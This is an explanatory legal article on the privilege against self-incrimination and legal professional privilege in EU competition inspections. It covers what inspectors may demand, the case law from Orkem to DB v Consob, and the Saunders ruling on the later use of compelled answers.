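# Self-incrimination and legal privilege in business inspections: what inspectors can ask and take

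## What inspectors can demand and the two rights that limit it

Officials who inspect a company can usually enter its premises, read its records and question its staff. In Europe, two rights limit what they can obtain. The privilege against self-incrimination protects people, and to a lesser extent companies, from having to supply evidence of their own offences. Legal professional privilege, or legal privilege, protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from disclosure to the officials. The EU's courts developed both rights in competition cases, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates cartels and abuses of market power. The same rules now matter to AI developers because a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office inspect some of them.

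Suppose Commission officials inspect a software company that they suspect of shutting out a rival. One official asks an engineer why the team withdrew a feature from the rival's customers, and the engineer explains. The official then asks for the file in which the team recorded the decision, and the engineer hands it over. Meanwhile, a second official copies a manager's mailbox of forty thousand messages, including a dozen from an outside law firm about whether the decision was legal.

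In law, three different things happened that morning. The engineer's answer did not exist until an official demanded it under threat of a fine on the company. The file already existed (lawyers call it a pre-existing document), but the officials needed somebody to hand it over. The officials found and copied the mailbox themselves.

The privilege against self-incrimination applies most firmly to compelled answers. The European courts differ on whether it ever covers a pre-existing document that someone has to hand over, and it gives little or no protection against what officials find on their own. Legal privilege depends on who wrote to whom and why, regardless of how the officials obtained the law firm's emails. If the lawyer had been an employee of the company, the emails would have had no protection under the EU Court of Justice's 2010 ruling in *Akzo Nobel*.

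### Requests, interviews and inspections

The officials' powers come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), which has governed EU competition investigations since May 2004. EU legislators reused its powers to enter premises and examine records almost word for word in the inspection article of the Digital Markets Act, the 2022 law on large online platforms, as a comparison with the text in Prighter's *Powers to conduct inspections* shows.

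The Commission does much of its fact-finding through written requests for information under Article 18. A company may decline a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. A company must answer a request made by decision, and the Commission can then also fine it for an incomplete or late answer. The company's legal representatives or lawyers send the reply, so there is time to think about the wording. The form of the request also matters for the privilege against self-incrimination, because the privilege protects against compulsion. Van Cleynenbreugel (2023), in *The Privilege against Self-Incrimination in EU Competition Law*, points out that a company that hands over incriminating material voluntarily cannot rely on it. Companies can also object that a request is too broad. According to Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley (2025), in *Cartels 2025*, a few have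 done so successfully, since the case law forbids requests that are "excessively succinct, vague or generic".

Article 19 lets the Commission interview anyone who consents, and the regulation sets no fine for refusing or for giving a misleading answer. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) reported that the Commission was considering mandatory interviews as part of a revision of the regulation. Respondents to the public consultation insisted that compulsory interviews would have to come with legal representation and protection against self-incrimination, according to a summary by another law firm, Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026). MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026.

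Officials can also carry out inspections, often called dawn raids when they are unannounced. Article 20 allows them to enter business premises, examine records in any medium, take copies, and seal rooms or cabinets. They may also ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents related to the subject of the inspection, and record the answers. The engineer was questioned under this last power. The limit on subject matter makes it narrower than a general power of interrogation, but officials don't need anyone's consent to use it.

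A company may turn away officials who carry only a written authorisation. It must submit if the Commission has ordered the inspection by decision, and if the company resists, the member state must help the officials, with police where necessary. Where national law requires a judge to approve that help, the judge checks that the decision is authentic and that the force envisaged is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection was necessary. To inspect a private home under Article 21, the Commission always needs a judge's prior approval and a reasonable suspicion that business records relevant to a serious infringement are there. The officials may enter the home and examine and copy records, but Article 21 does not give them the power to demand explanations.

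The penalties differ with the tool:

| Tool | May the company refuse? | Grounds for a fine of up to 1% of yearly turnover | Daily penalty to force compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | Yes | Incorrect or misleading information | No |
| Request by decision | No | Incorrect, incomplete, misleading or late information | Yes |
| Interview | Yes | None | No |
| Inspection without a decision | Yes | Incomplete records, incorrect or misleading answers, broken seals | No |
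| Inspection by decision | No | The same, and refusing to submit or to answer fully | Yes |

The daily penalty can reach 5% of average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €100 million for misleading an inspector and about €1.4 million for each day it refuses to comply with a decision. The maximum fine for the infringement under investigation is 10% of turnover, or €1 billion for the same company. A company with something serious to hide might prefer the smaller fine, though paying it would not end the investigation.

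If the engineer gave a wrong answer and had no authority to speak for the company, the Commission sets a deadline for the company to correct it and can fine the company if it doesn't.

### Copies and "seizure"

European Commission officials normally take copies of documents and leave the originals with the company, so newspaper reports that they "seized" documents are imprecise. The Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024) describes what officials may search and copy. They may search servers, cloud services, laptops and phones, including private devices that staff use for work if they find them on the premises. They can keep a storage device until the end of the visit, but usually they make a forensic duplicate (an exact copy, which can include recovered data) and search that. If they run out of time, they can take a copy of the unsearched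 data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite the company to watch them open it.

Copying a document can affect the right against self-incrimination and legal privilege as much as seizing it. A copy of an incriminating email proves as much as the original, and officials who have read a lawyer's advice still know what it says after they return it. What happens before officials copy or read a document therefore matters more than who keeps it. The company may consult an outside lawyer during the inspection, but the officials need not wait for the lawyer to arrive and will accept only a short delay. Before the officials add their selection to the case file, the company can review it and claim legal privilege over particular items.

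The line between finding a document and making someone produce it is also harder to draw when records are digital. The European Commission expects the company to run commands on its own systems, block user accounts and help with administrator access, so officials may "find" a mailbox with a good deal of compelled help. But this help is technical, and the person giving it does not have to explain what the emails mean or admit that they exist.

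### Where the two rights come from

The articles of the regulation mention neither right. Nor did its predecessor, Regulation 17 of 1962, although a report to the European Parliament had proposed including both. Vesterdorf (2004), then president of the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court), recounts this history in *Legal Professional Privilege and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination in EC Law*. In this account, the Council gave companies a right to be heard only after the Commission had sent its formal objections. By then, staff might have made admissions out of fear of a fine, and the company might have had to surrender papers it wrote to prepare its own defence. The judges developed the two protections case by case.

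Vesterdorf's two examples also show the purpose of each right. The privilege against self-incrimination requires the authority to prove its case without forcing the accused to confess. It also guards against false confessions, since innocent people sometimes confess under pressure. Legal privilege exists so that clients can tell their lawyers everything and get frank advice. Few would be so open if inspectors could read the correspondence.

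When the Council of the European Union replaced Regulation 17, it summarized the case law on self-incrimination in recital 23 of the new regulation. Under that recital, the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement, but the company must answer factual questions and provide documents, even if the Commission can then use them to prove the infringement. The Court of Justice had reached this compromise in *Orkem* in 1989.

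Two courts oversee inspectors' powers and the rights that limit them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in Luxembourg, rules on EU law and reviews the Commission's decisions. It applies the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Article 7 of the Charter protects private life, home and communications. Article 47 guarantees a fair trial and the possibility of legal advice, and Article 48 guarantees the presumption of innocence and the rights of the defence. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to a separate and larger organisation, the Council of Europe, and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and allows the state to interfere only where the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society,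 for instance to prevent crime or protect the economy.

The right against self-incrimination is a fair-trial right, protected by Article 6 of the Convention and Articles 47 and 48 of the Charter. Legal privilege also draws on those articles, as well as on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects correspondence, and Article 7 of the Charter, which protects communications. None of these articles mentions self-incrimination or legal privilege.

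The EU has not yet joined the Convention, though it has promised to, so a company cannot take the Commission to the Strasbourg court. That court's case law still affects Commission inspections through Article 52(3) of the Charter, which requires rights that correspond to Convention rights to have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect more. As Van Cleynenbreugel reads it, the CJEU must provide at least the same level of protection as Strasbourg but need not copy its tests. It is debatable whether the CJEU's protection against self-incrimination meets that level, and this causes much of the uncertainty about what inspectors may demand.

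### When a fine counts as criminal

Some of the strongest guarantees in Article 6, including the presumption of innocence, apply to people who face a "criminal charge". A competition fine does not look like a criminal charge, because no prosecutor is involved, nobody goes to prison, and the Council stated in Article 23(5) of the regulation that the Commission's fines "shall not be of a criminal law nature".

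That declaration does not settle much in Strasbourg. The European Court of Human Rights gives "criminal charge" its own meaning, because a state could otherwise escape Article 6 by renaming its crimes as regulatory offences. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025), it considers how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and how severe a penalty the person risks. These are the *Engel* criteria, named after a 1976 case about Dutch soldiers. The classification is only a starting point. A rule that applies to businesses generally and carries a fine meant to punish and deter can be criminal under the other two criteria. The CJEU uses the same criteria under the Charter, and repeated them in *Case C-590/24*.

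The European Court of Human Rights applied this reasoning to competition law in *Affaire A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011). The Italian competition authority had fined Menarini €6 million in 2003 for fixing prices and sharing out the market in diabetes tests, as Bronckers and Vallery recount. The judges held that the fine was criminal for the purposes of Article 6, but they did not object to an administrative authority imposing it. According to Berrisch's *The EU Courts Play a Crucial Role in Ensuring Compliance* (2014), review by the Italian courts was sufficient. *Menarini* concerned a national authority, but it is hard to see why a Commission fine of up to 10% of turnover would be treated differently.

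Proceedings that count as criminal in this sense do not necessarily carry the full protection of a murder trial. The Strasbourg court distinguishes a hard core of criminal law from cases outside it, such as those over tax surcharges and competition fines, where the guarantees need not apply "with their full stringency". Authorities rely on that phrase. Companies can reply that, as Van Cleynenbreugel notes, the court has also held that the privilege against self-incrimination applies to every type of criminal offence, from the simplest to the most complex. The two statements are compatible, but only because neither fixes how much protection a company gets outside the core.

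Timing also matters, because Article 6 protects someone who already faces a charge. The Strasbourg court again looks at substance, so a person questioned about their suspected part in an offence can count as charged even if officials call them a witness. A traveller who answers questions at a border, where officers need no suspicion of an offence, does not count as charged. By that test, an inspection of a suspected cartel looks much like a charge, unlike a routine check on a company that nobody suspects.

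### Companies and people

EU competition law applies to "undertakings", its term for businesses of any legal form, so the Commission can fine the software company but not the engineer. In many inspections the engineer will have nothing to worry about, but some member states punish individuals for competition offences under their own law, and competition authorities in the EU share evidence with one another.

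Under Article 12(3) of the regulation, an authority that receives evidence from another authority may use it to punish an individual only if the sender's law has similar penalties for individuals, or if the sender collected it with the same respect for the individual's defence rights as the receiver's own law requires. In the second case, the receiver cannot use the evidence to impose a prison sentence. The regulation sets no equivalent condition for companies, on the view that they face the same type of penalties everywhere and have similar enough defence rights.

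The reasons for the privilege against self-incrimination apply more strongly to people than to companies, because a company cannot panic under questioning or be imprisoned. The courts have therefore given companies a narrow right, which does little more than stop the Commission from forcing them to make admissions. An individual suspect has a right to silence that can extend to purely factual questions.

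A company can only speak through people, so an answer given in an inspection can affect both the company and the employee who gives it. When the official asked about the withdrawn feature, the engineer was answering for the company but might also have been giving evidence for a later case against the engineer personally. An employee who refuses to answer for that reason exposes the company to a fine for an incomplete answer, and the regulation has no rule for that conflict.

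## Questions to a company: no forced admission of an infringement

The rule on what a company must answer comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Orkem / Comissão* (*Orkem v Commission*, 1989). The Commission was investigating a suspected cartel in thermoplastics. Its officials inspected a subsidiary of Orkem, a French company, and then asked for information in writing, without success. On 9 November 1987 the Commission adopted a decision ordering Orkem to answer. The questions were about meetings between producers, prices, sales quotas and exchanges of statistics. Orkem asked the Court to annul the decision.

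Orkem mainly argued that the Commission was forcing it to confess and to inform on other companies. It also complained that the Commission was using a written request to get documents that only inspectors could collect, and was asking for things it did not need. The Court rejected these two complaints. Requests and inspections are independent tools, so the Commission may demand in writing a document that its inspectors failed to copy. It may also keep asking for information after it has evidence of an infringement, for instance to find out how long it lasted and who else took part.

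### No general right to silence

The Court interpreted Regulation 17, then in force, as imposing a duty of active cooperation, under which a company must make available all the information it has on the subject of the investigation. Orkem therefore had to base its claim to a right to silence on the laws of the member states, Article 6 of the Convention, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966.

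The Court accepted none of them. The member states generally gave the right only to a natural person facing criminal proceedings, so they shared no principle that covered companies suspected of economic offences. The Covenant gives the right not to testify against oneself or confess guilt only to people accused of a crime before a court. The Court was willing to assume that a company could rely on Article 6, but found no right against self-incrimination in its wording or in the Strasbourg case law. That was correct in October 1989, but the case law changed in February 1993, when the Strasbourg court decided *Funke*.

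The Court then derived a narrower protection from the rights of the defence. It held that some of these rights must apply from the preliminary inquiry onwards, because a company that has already had to confess gains little from a chance to reply to the Commission's formal objections. The Commission may compel a company to state facts and hand over related documents, even if they help to prove the infringement, but it may not compel the company to give answers that "might involve an admission on its part of the existence of an infringement" that the Commission has to prove.

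That English wording comes from *Solvay v Commission*, which the Court of Justice (1989) decided on the same day. In that case, a Belgian company challenged a similar decision, and the Court annulled the questions with the same numbers on the same grounds.

The rule's reference to what the Commission has to prove explains much of it. The Court was protecting the burden of proof more than a right to silence. The Commission can require a company to supply facts, however damaging, as long as the Commission itself has to conclude from them that there was an infringement.

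### The questions in Orkem

The Court examined the four groups of questions in turn and upheld everything the Commission had asked about meetings of producers. In the English translation, quoted in the case summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Commission sought only factual information on the "circumstances" of the meetings and the capacity in which people attended. The Portuguese translation has *teor*, which is closer to "content"; the language of the case was French. The difference affects whether a company must report what people said at the meetings, and *Orkem* alone does not give a clear answer.

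The Commission could ask for facts about what the producers' price initiatives covered and how they worked, but not about their purpose. The Court annulled a question about "every step or concerted measure which may have been envisaged or adopted" to support the initiatives, because answering it would have required Orkem to confess that it had joined a price-fixing agreement or had meant to.

The Court also annulled two questions about quotas. The Commission had demanded the rules of any system for allocating sales targets or quotas, and a description of any method for checking each year that the participants kept to them. Although both questions look like requests for facts and neither mentioned anyone's purpose, a company cannot describe the rules of a quota system without conceding that there was one, and competitors who share out a market by quota are breaking the law.

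The Court upheld the remaining questions, so Orkem had to state what production and sales information it had given to other producers and what statistics it had supplied to Fides, through which the producers exchanged figures. The Court treated these answers as facts about how an information exchange worked, even though they might well help to prove a cartel.

### Purposes and decisions in Mannesmannröhren-Werke

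The Court of First Instance's judgment in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001) showed which parts of a single question a company must answer. The Commission suspected European and Japanese producers of steel tubes of fixing prices in groups known to the trade as the "Europe-Japan Club" and the "Special Circle". After several inspections, it sent the German producer Mannesmann a request for information in August 1997. Mannesmann's lawyers answered some of the questions and declined four. In May 1998 the Commission ordered the company to answer those four and threatened a penalty of ECU 1,000 a day (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro).

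Three of the four questions were almost identical. For each series of meetings since 1984, the Commission wanted:

- the dates, the places and the names of the companies that took part;
- the names of Mannesmann's representatives and their travel documents;
- copies of invitations, agendas, minutes, internal memoranda and other records;
- for any meeting without surviving documents, a description of its purpose, the decisions adopted and the type of documents received.

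The Court upheld the first three demands as requests for purely factual information and existing documents. It annulled the last because the Commission clearly suspected that the purpose of the meetings was to agree on prices, so describing that purpose and the decisions could amount to confessing to a cartel. The Commission had asked for the description only in case documents were missing, but Mannesmann might still have had to provide it.

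Mannesmann had to hand over any minutes that recorded a price agreement, but if it had kept none, it did not have to write down what its managers remembered. This rule has the slightly odd effect of leaving a company with poor records better off than one with good records, at least until inspectors find another participant's minutes.

The fourth question was about four agreements from 1962 that the producers had notified to the German cartel office. The Commission asked how they related to the two clubs, and how far the agreements and the clubs' decisions had influenced each other. It argued that the question was purely factual, but the Court annulled all of it because Mannesmann would have had to give its own assessment of decisions that the Commission regarded as possible infringements.

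The Commission itself accepted that it could not question companies about the intention, aim or purpose of a practice. It lost because the Court applied that principle to the wording of the Commission's questions.

### Recital 23 and a working test

Recital 23 of the 2002 regulation, which separates admissions from "factual questions", summarises *Orkem* but leaves out part of the ruling. The Court objected to answers that *might involve* an admission, and it annulled the quota questions although they were factual in form. Someone who read only the recital could conclude that a company must answer any question about facts.

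As a rough rule for most questions, a company must say who met whom, when and where. It may refuse to state the meeting's purpose or what the participants decided if the Commission suspects them of fixing prices. It may also refuse any question it cannot answer without admitting that the suspected agreement existed.

Suppose the Commission suspects that the software company and two rivals fixed their subscription prices over a series of dinners. Its questions would sort roughly as follows:

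| Question to the company | Must it answer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| On which dates did your sales director dine with the rivals' sales directors, and who else came? | Yes | Dates and names are facts |
| Please send the restaurant bills, diary entries and any notes of the dinners. | Yes | The documents already exist, and this holds even if the notes record a deal |
| When did you change your prices, and by how much? | Yes | These are facts about the company's own conduct |
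| Which sales figures did you send to the rivals? | Yes | The Court upheld a similar question in *Orkem* |
| What was the purpose of the dinners? | No | An honest answer could be a confession |
| What did the directors decide on 4 March? | No | The Court annulled this kind of question in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* |
| How did you check that everyone kept to the agreed prices? | No | Any description concedes that there were agreed prices |
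| Did your sales director agree with the rivals to raise prices? | No, on the better view | The question is about a fact, but the fact is the infringement |

A company may be able to refuse a question in one investigation but not in another, depending on what the Commission suspects. If the Commission suspected nothing about the dinner of 4 March and wanted only to know whether the directors chose a venue for a trade fair, the answer would not admit an infringement. A company therefore has to know what the investigation is about before it can tell which questions it may refuse.

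The table also leaves out the questions that fill most modern questionnaires. These questions ask a company to compile figures about its business for the Commission and sometimes to comment on them.

### The cement questionnaires

In March 2011 the Commission ordered a group of cement producers to answer such questionnaires. The questionnaire ran to 79 pages for Buzzi Unicem, an Italian producer, and 94 for Schwenk, a German one. Each company had twelve weeks to answer the first ten sets of questions and two weeks for the last set, on contacts and meetings. Buzzi Unicem said it had to go through almost every transaction of the previous ten years to find some of the figures.

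In 2014, the General Court ruled on Buzzi Unicem's objections to the Commission's questions. According to Lexgo's *The General Court confirmed the Commission's powers of investigation*, only questions that were not "purely factual" needed to be checked for self-incrimination. Requests to compile data were purely factual, so Buzzi Unicem had to comply with them. Question 1D, which asked for the company's opinion on the best way to calculate its quarterly gross margins, caused the most trouble on self-incrimination.

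The judges did not accept Question 1D as purely factual. They described the company's answer as "effectively a commentary on the level of its profit margins" and accepted that it might be evidence of anti-competitive practices. They upheld the question anyway, because the company could offer a different interpretation of its answer later in the procedure or on appeal.

Nils Wahl was the advocate general on the appeal, a member of the Court of Justice who gives the judges a public but non-binding opinion before they rule. Wahl (2015), in *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, argued that the General Court had erred at both steps. He considered it important, but not decisive, whether a question is factual. If the Commission asks whether a company's representatives agreed at a meeting to raise prices, it is asking about a fact, but a "yes" is an express admission. Wahl added that the questions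 the Court had rejected in *Orkem* and *Solvay* were also purely factual. He thought the judges should ask whether an answer would be equivalent to admitting an infringement, a formula the Court of Justice had used in a 2002 case about a PVC cartel.

Wahl found the General Court's treatment of question 1D "rather puzzling". The regulation gives a company the right to have the courts review a decision requesting information, and that right is empty if the judges can always tell the company to make its point later. Wahl did not think it necessary to decide whether question 1D was unlawful. But it resembled the quota questions in *Orkem* and *Solvay*, and one could not clearly rule out that the Commission was trying to draw out an admission of price coordination.

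Wahl's reading fits *Orkem* better than the General Court's, because the General Court's first step would have allowed the quota questions. But Wahl's reading makes the rule less predictable. A lawyer can usually tell whether a question is about facts, but may have to guess whether the answer would be equivalent to an admission.

In March 2016 the Court of Justice decided all four cement appeals on a different ground, without resolving the dispute. It held that the General Court had erred in finding the Commission's requests "adequately reasoned", in the words of a client alert co-written by Dodeller. The Commission had described the suspected infringements as restrictions on trade flows, market-sharing, price coordination and "related anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products. By the time it sent the questionnaires, it had carried out two rounds of inspections and worked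 on the case for more than two years, so it could have been more precise.

Willkie's *Court of Justice annuls a request* (2016) notes that the duty to give reasons also protects companies from incriminating themselves. Wahl explained that Buzzi Unicem had been "left in the dark" about the scope of the investigation, so it could not easily tell which answers would amount to admissions. A company that receives a vague request may find it easier to challenge the reasons given for it than to argue about each question. The Commission had closed the cement case in 2015 without finding an infringement.

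In the General Court's *Schwenk Zement KG v European Commission* (2014), the Commission had asked Schwenk what duties two named employees had had since 2001. It had then asked for a list of all their meetings and other contacts, written or oral, with other cement manufacturers in Germany over periods of seven and three years. It also wanted to know the dates, who had attended and who had called the meetings, and it asked for every related email, agenda, travel document and handwritten note.

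Under *Orkem* and *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*, Schwenk would probably have had to answer all of this, since the Commission did not ask what the contacts were for. But the Court found that two weeks was too short for Schwenk to trace even the most informal contacts and check that its answer was complete, correct and not misleading, given that it risked a fine if the answer was not. The Court annulled the whole set of questions for that reason, so it did not examine Schwenk's separate argument about its rights of defence.

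In the cement cases, the General Court also held that a company may have to compile data that it has but has never put together. Wahl agreed, although the resulting spreadsheet is not a pre-existing document. A company does not have to look for information that only third parties hold. Wahl would also have stopped the Commission from dictating the format in such detail that it was in effect "outsourcing" the preparation of its case to the suspect. The questions to Buzzi Unicem came with almost 30 pages of instructions and templates, which specified even the names of the spreadsheets and the use of spaces.

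### Where the protection stops

The rule protects a company from questions by authorities that can punish it, but not from a private opponent's questions in a civil court, as the Court of Justice held in *Otto BV v Postbank NV* (1993). Otto, a Dutch mail-order company, received about half its customers' payments by giro slip through Postbank, which decided to charge it 0.45 guilders a slip from July 1991. Otto suspected that the banks had fixed the charge between them. Before deciding whether to sue, Otto asked a court in Amsterdam to examine Postbank's managers as witnesses. Postbank replied that under *Orkem* it could refuse to answer questions if the answers would admit a breach of competition law.

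The Court of Justice held that EU law gave Postbank no right to refuse to answer questions on the ground that it would be admitting an infringement. That right stops public authorities from forcing admissions that could lead to penalties, and a dispute between two private parties cannot lead to a penalty. National law may give more protection. Dutch rules allowed witnesses to refuse to give evidence that would expose them or close relatives to criminal prosecution, although the court could draw adverse conclusions when a party to the case stayed silent.

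Postbank reasonably objected that the Commission could wait for Otto to extract the admissions and then collect them. The Court prevented this with a use limit, a rule that allows someone to compel an answer but restricts what an authority may do with it afterwards. If the Commission could not have obtained the information with its own powers, neither it nor a national authority may use it to establish an infringement in proceedings that could lead to a penalty, or as evidence to justify opening an investigation. The company's answers can still be used against it in the civil case, where damages can be large.

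The *Orkem* protection depends on compulsion, so a company does not need it when it receives a simple request, which it can decline. Under Regulation 17, the Commission had to send a simple request first. It can now go directly to a decision, as it did with Schwenk, so a company may first see the hard questions in a decision that also carries the threat of fines.

Such a company can refuse the questions it considers unlawful, answer the rest and challenge the decision, as Mannesmann did. If a question it refused turns out to be lawful, it has given an incomplete answer. The possible penalty for that has risen considerably since Mannesmann faced ECU 1,000 a day, because the daily maximum now rises with a company's turnover. A more cautious company can answer and sue afterwards. In *Schwenk* the General Court rejected the Commission's argument that a company that had already replied had nothing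 to gain from a ruling, because an annulment can oblige the Commission to put matters right and prevents it from doing the same thing again.

*Orkem* and *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* both concerned written questions, which lawyers had weeks to consider. Their reasoning should also cover questions that officials put to staff during an inspection, since the Court of First Instance held that the protection applies from the first stage of an investigation. In practice, the protection is harder to use in an inspection, because an engineer who is asked "what was the meeting for?" has a few seconds to notice that the company may refuse to answer.

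### Whether facts should count

A list of the directors' dinners could persuade a judge about as well as a confession if a price rise followed each dinner a week later. If the privilege is meant to stop an authority from making suspects convict themselves, it is not obvious why it should cover the confession but not the list.

Mannesmann relied on *Funke* to argue that Article 6 of the Convention protects a company from having to incriminate itself by any positive action, including searching its own files for minutes and travel expenses under threat of a penalty. The Commission answered that the Strasbourg court had never applied this right to companies or to competition proceedings, and had recognised it only in traditional criminal cases, where the accused could go to prison. It added that it could not enforce competition law in practice if companies had no duty to help establish the facts.

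The judges largely sided with the Commission. They held that an absolute right to silence would go further than the rights of defence require and would be "an unjustified hindrance" to enforcement. They did not decide how far Article 6 reaches, saying that a company could not invoke the Convention directly before them and that EU law already gave equivalent protection. Mannesmann could not rely on the Charter either, because the EU institutions had proclaimed it only in December 2000, more than two years after the challenged decision. A court could not dispose of the argument so quickly today, because the Charter is now binding and ties its fair-trial rights to the Convention's.

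The argument from enforcement is strongest for secret cartels, because often only the participants know who met whom, and they have good reason to leave little on paper. The argument is weaker where inspectors have already copied the company's mailboxes and could work out most of the dates themselves.

The judges also pointed out that a company can argue later that its facts and documents mean something other than what the Commission thinks. That is a fair answer when the facts are ambiguous, since competitors do meet for lawful reasons and the company can say what those reasons were. It helps little when the facts have only one plausible explanation. As question 1D showed, the same argument would also let the Commission demand outright confessions, as long as companies could retract them on appeal.

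The burden of proof better justifies the line between asking for facts and forcing an admission. If a company supplies only dates and names, the Commission must still show that they amount to an agreement, and judges can check its reasoning. A confession removes the need for that reasoning and leaves a court less to check. This justification works as long as the facts are distinct from the infringement. In a cartel case they are sometimes the same, because the agreement is both a fact and the offence. The choice between Wahl's approach and the General Court's matters most for questions about such facts.

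The Court of Justice has kept the narrow rule for companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), it declined to extend that rule to individuals, who may also refuse to answer factual questions.

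## Questions to individual employees: the right to silence and limits on later use

The wider protection for individuals owes much to the trial of Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the drinks company Guinness. In early 1986 Guinness was bidding against Argyll to take over Distillers. Both bidders offered their own shares as part of the price, so each needed its share price to stay high. Guinness's share price rose dramatically because some buyers were purchasing shares to support it. Guinness had secretly promised to use company money to cover their losses and, in some cases, to pay them large fees. It made most of the payments against false invoices.

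The British government appointed inspectors to investigate the company. They interviewed Saunders nine times between February and June 1987, with his lawyers present, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996). The Companies Act 1985 required him to answer, even if the answer incriminated him. If he had refused, a court could have fined him or sent him to prison for up to two years.

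In January, before the first of these interviews, the inspectors told the government they had concrete evidence of crimes. Later that month they met officials and prosecutors, who discussed possible charges and listed Saunders among the potential accused. The officials let the inspectors carry on and passed the transcripts to the prosecutors. The police did not receive a formal request to investigate until May.

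The prosecutors spent three days reading the transcripts to the jury. Saunders then testified that he had known nothing about the promises or the fees. To show that he was lying, the prosecutors quoted his answers to the inspectors, whom he had told that he had agreed to a £5 million success fee for a man who helped with the bid. The jury convicted him on twelve counts. The judge sentenced him to five years in prison, which the Court of Appeal later halved.

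### Why the violation lay in the use

The Strasbourg court held by sixteen votes to four that Saunders's trial had been unfair because the prosecutors used his answers to the inspectors to incriminate him. It found no fault with the interviews themselves. The inspectors could only establish facts, and nobody had argued that Article 6 applied to their work. The court had said in an earlier case that applying trial guarantees to such inquiries would unduly hamper the regulation of complex business.

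The British government replied that Saunders had never confessed to anything, and that his answers were either denials or, if true, would have supported his defence. The judges disagreed, because some of his answers showed that he knew about the payments. They also held that the right covers compelled denials and "mere information on questions of fact", because a prosecutor can use these to contradict what the accused says later.

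Suppose a sales director tells an inspector that she had dinner with two rivals on 4 March. She has admitted nothing unlawful. But if she tells a jury two years later that she hardly knew them, the prosecutor can read out her earlier answer, and the jury may stop believing the rest of her evidence. No one could have known on the day of the interview which of her answers would later harm her.

The government also argued that complex fraud is so hard to prove that the public interest justified using the answers. The Court held that the right applies to every kind of crime, and that the public interest cannot justify using compelled answers to incriminate someone at trial. It did not decide whether the right is absolute, and its ruling did not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents that officials obtain with a warrant.

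Saunders claimed about £3.7 million for lost earnings and expenses. The Court awarded him nothing for these losses, because it could not say whether the jury would have acquitted him without the transcripts. He received £75,000 towards his legal costs.

### The argument for using the answers

Martens (1996) made the fullest case against the ruling in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Martens Joined by Judge Kuris*. He accepted that suspects need protection from police pressure, partly because people under pressure may say untrue things. But senior lawyers and accountants had questioned Saunders, who had notice of their questions and his own lawyers beside him. The trial judge could exclude any answer that would make the trial unfair, and had excluded two of the nine interviews because they took place after Saunders was charged.

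Martens also thought that fraud differs from ordinary crime. After a robbery, the police know a crime has happened and look for the robber. Fraud investigators often have to find out whether there was a crime at all, and they may need the suspects' help to do it. If prosecutors then cannot use what the suspects said, people whose fraud has been discovered may go unpunished. The law lets the state compel a driver to take a breath test and use the result in court, so Martens saw no reason to rule out compelled answers in every case.

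This is a serious argument, but the UK's own law weakens it. Since 1987 the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes the largest frauds, had been able to compel answers that it generally could not use at the trial of the person who gave them. Parliament evidently thought that fraud prosecutions could succeed without those answers. The Court of Appeal had explained that answers given to company inspectors were treated differently because inspectors, unlike the Serious Fraud Office, are not prosecutors. But prosecutors received the transcripts of Saunders's interviews anyway, so the distinction did little to protect him.

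Martens also worried that if prosecutors may not use a compelled answer, then by the same logic they might not be allowed to use what it leads them to, such as a foreign bank account or a secret file. This worry is harder to answer, and the majority did not address it.

### Silence before the Italian markets regulator

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021) arose from an investigation by Consob, which regulates Italy's financial markets. Consob suspected DB of insider dealing over one week in February 2009 and summoned him as "a person aware of the facts". DB asked several times for a later date. When he came to the hearing, he declined to answer the questions, unlike Saunders, who had answered and objected later.

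In 2012 Consob fined DB €300,000 for insider dealing and unlawfully disclosing inside information, and another €50,000 for failing to cooperate. DB's challenge to the fines reached Italy's Constitutional Court, which doubted that the state could punish a suspect for staying silent. But the Italian rule on cooperation implemented EU law on market abuse, which required member states to penalise people who failed to cooperate with an investigation. So the Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required them to punish silence too, and if so, whether that requirement was compatible with the Charter.

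The Court of Justice treated the Strasbourg case law as the minimum that the Charter must guarantee. It held that a member state may not penalise a natural person who is "charged" if that person refuses to give answers that might establish their criminal liability or their liability for an offence punishable by criminal-type sanctions. The EU market-abuse legislation had no express exception for silence, but its wording allowed one, so the Court did not need to strike it down. Later in 2021, the Italian Constitutional Court struck down the Italian rule to the extent that it punished this kind of silence.

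The right covers facts as well as admissions. Following *Saunders*, the Court of Justice applied it to any factual information that may later support the prosecution and so affect the verdict or the penalty. *Veiled Irreverence of the Italian Constitutional Court* (Lonardo, 2021) likewise describes the right as covering questions on "merely factual circumstances". The sales director could therefore refuse to say whether she was at the dinner if she faced a penalty of her own, although her company would have to answer the same question under *Orkem*.

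The right to silence does not excuse someone who refuses to attend a hearing or keeps postponing it to gain time. A suspect must attend but may then decline to answer. DB's silence at the hearing was protected, but the repeated requests for a new date could still have been a problem if they were delaying tactics.

The questioners' powers explain why *Saunders* allowed compulsory questioning while *DB v Consob* forbade a penalty for refusing to answer. The company inspectors in *Saunders* could only report what they found, while Consob was investigating DB for an offence that it could punish itself. By 2021 the Strasbourg court had also held in several cases that a state breaches Article 6 if it penalises a person for not answering questions in proceedings that could end in a punitive fine.

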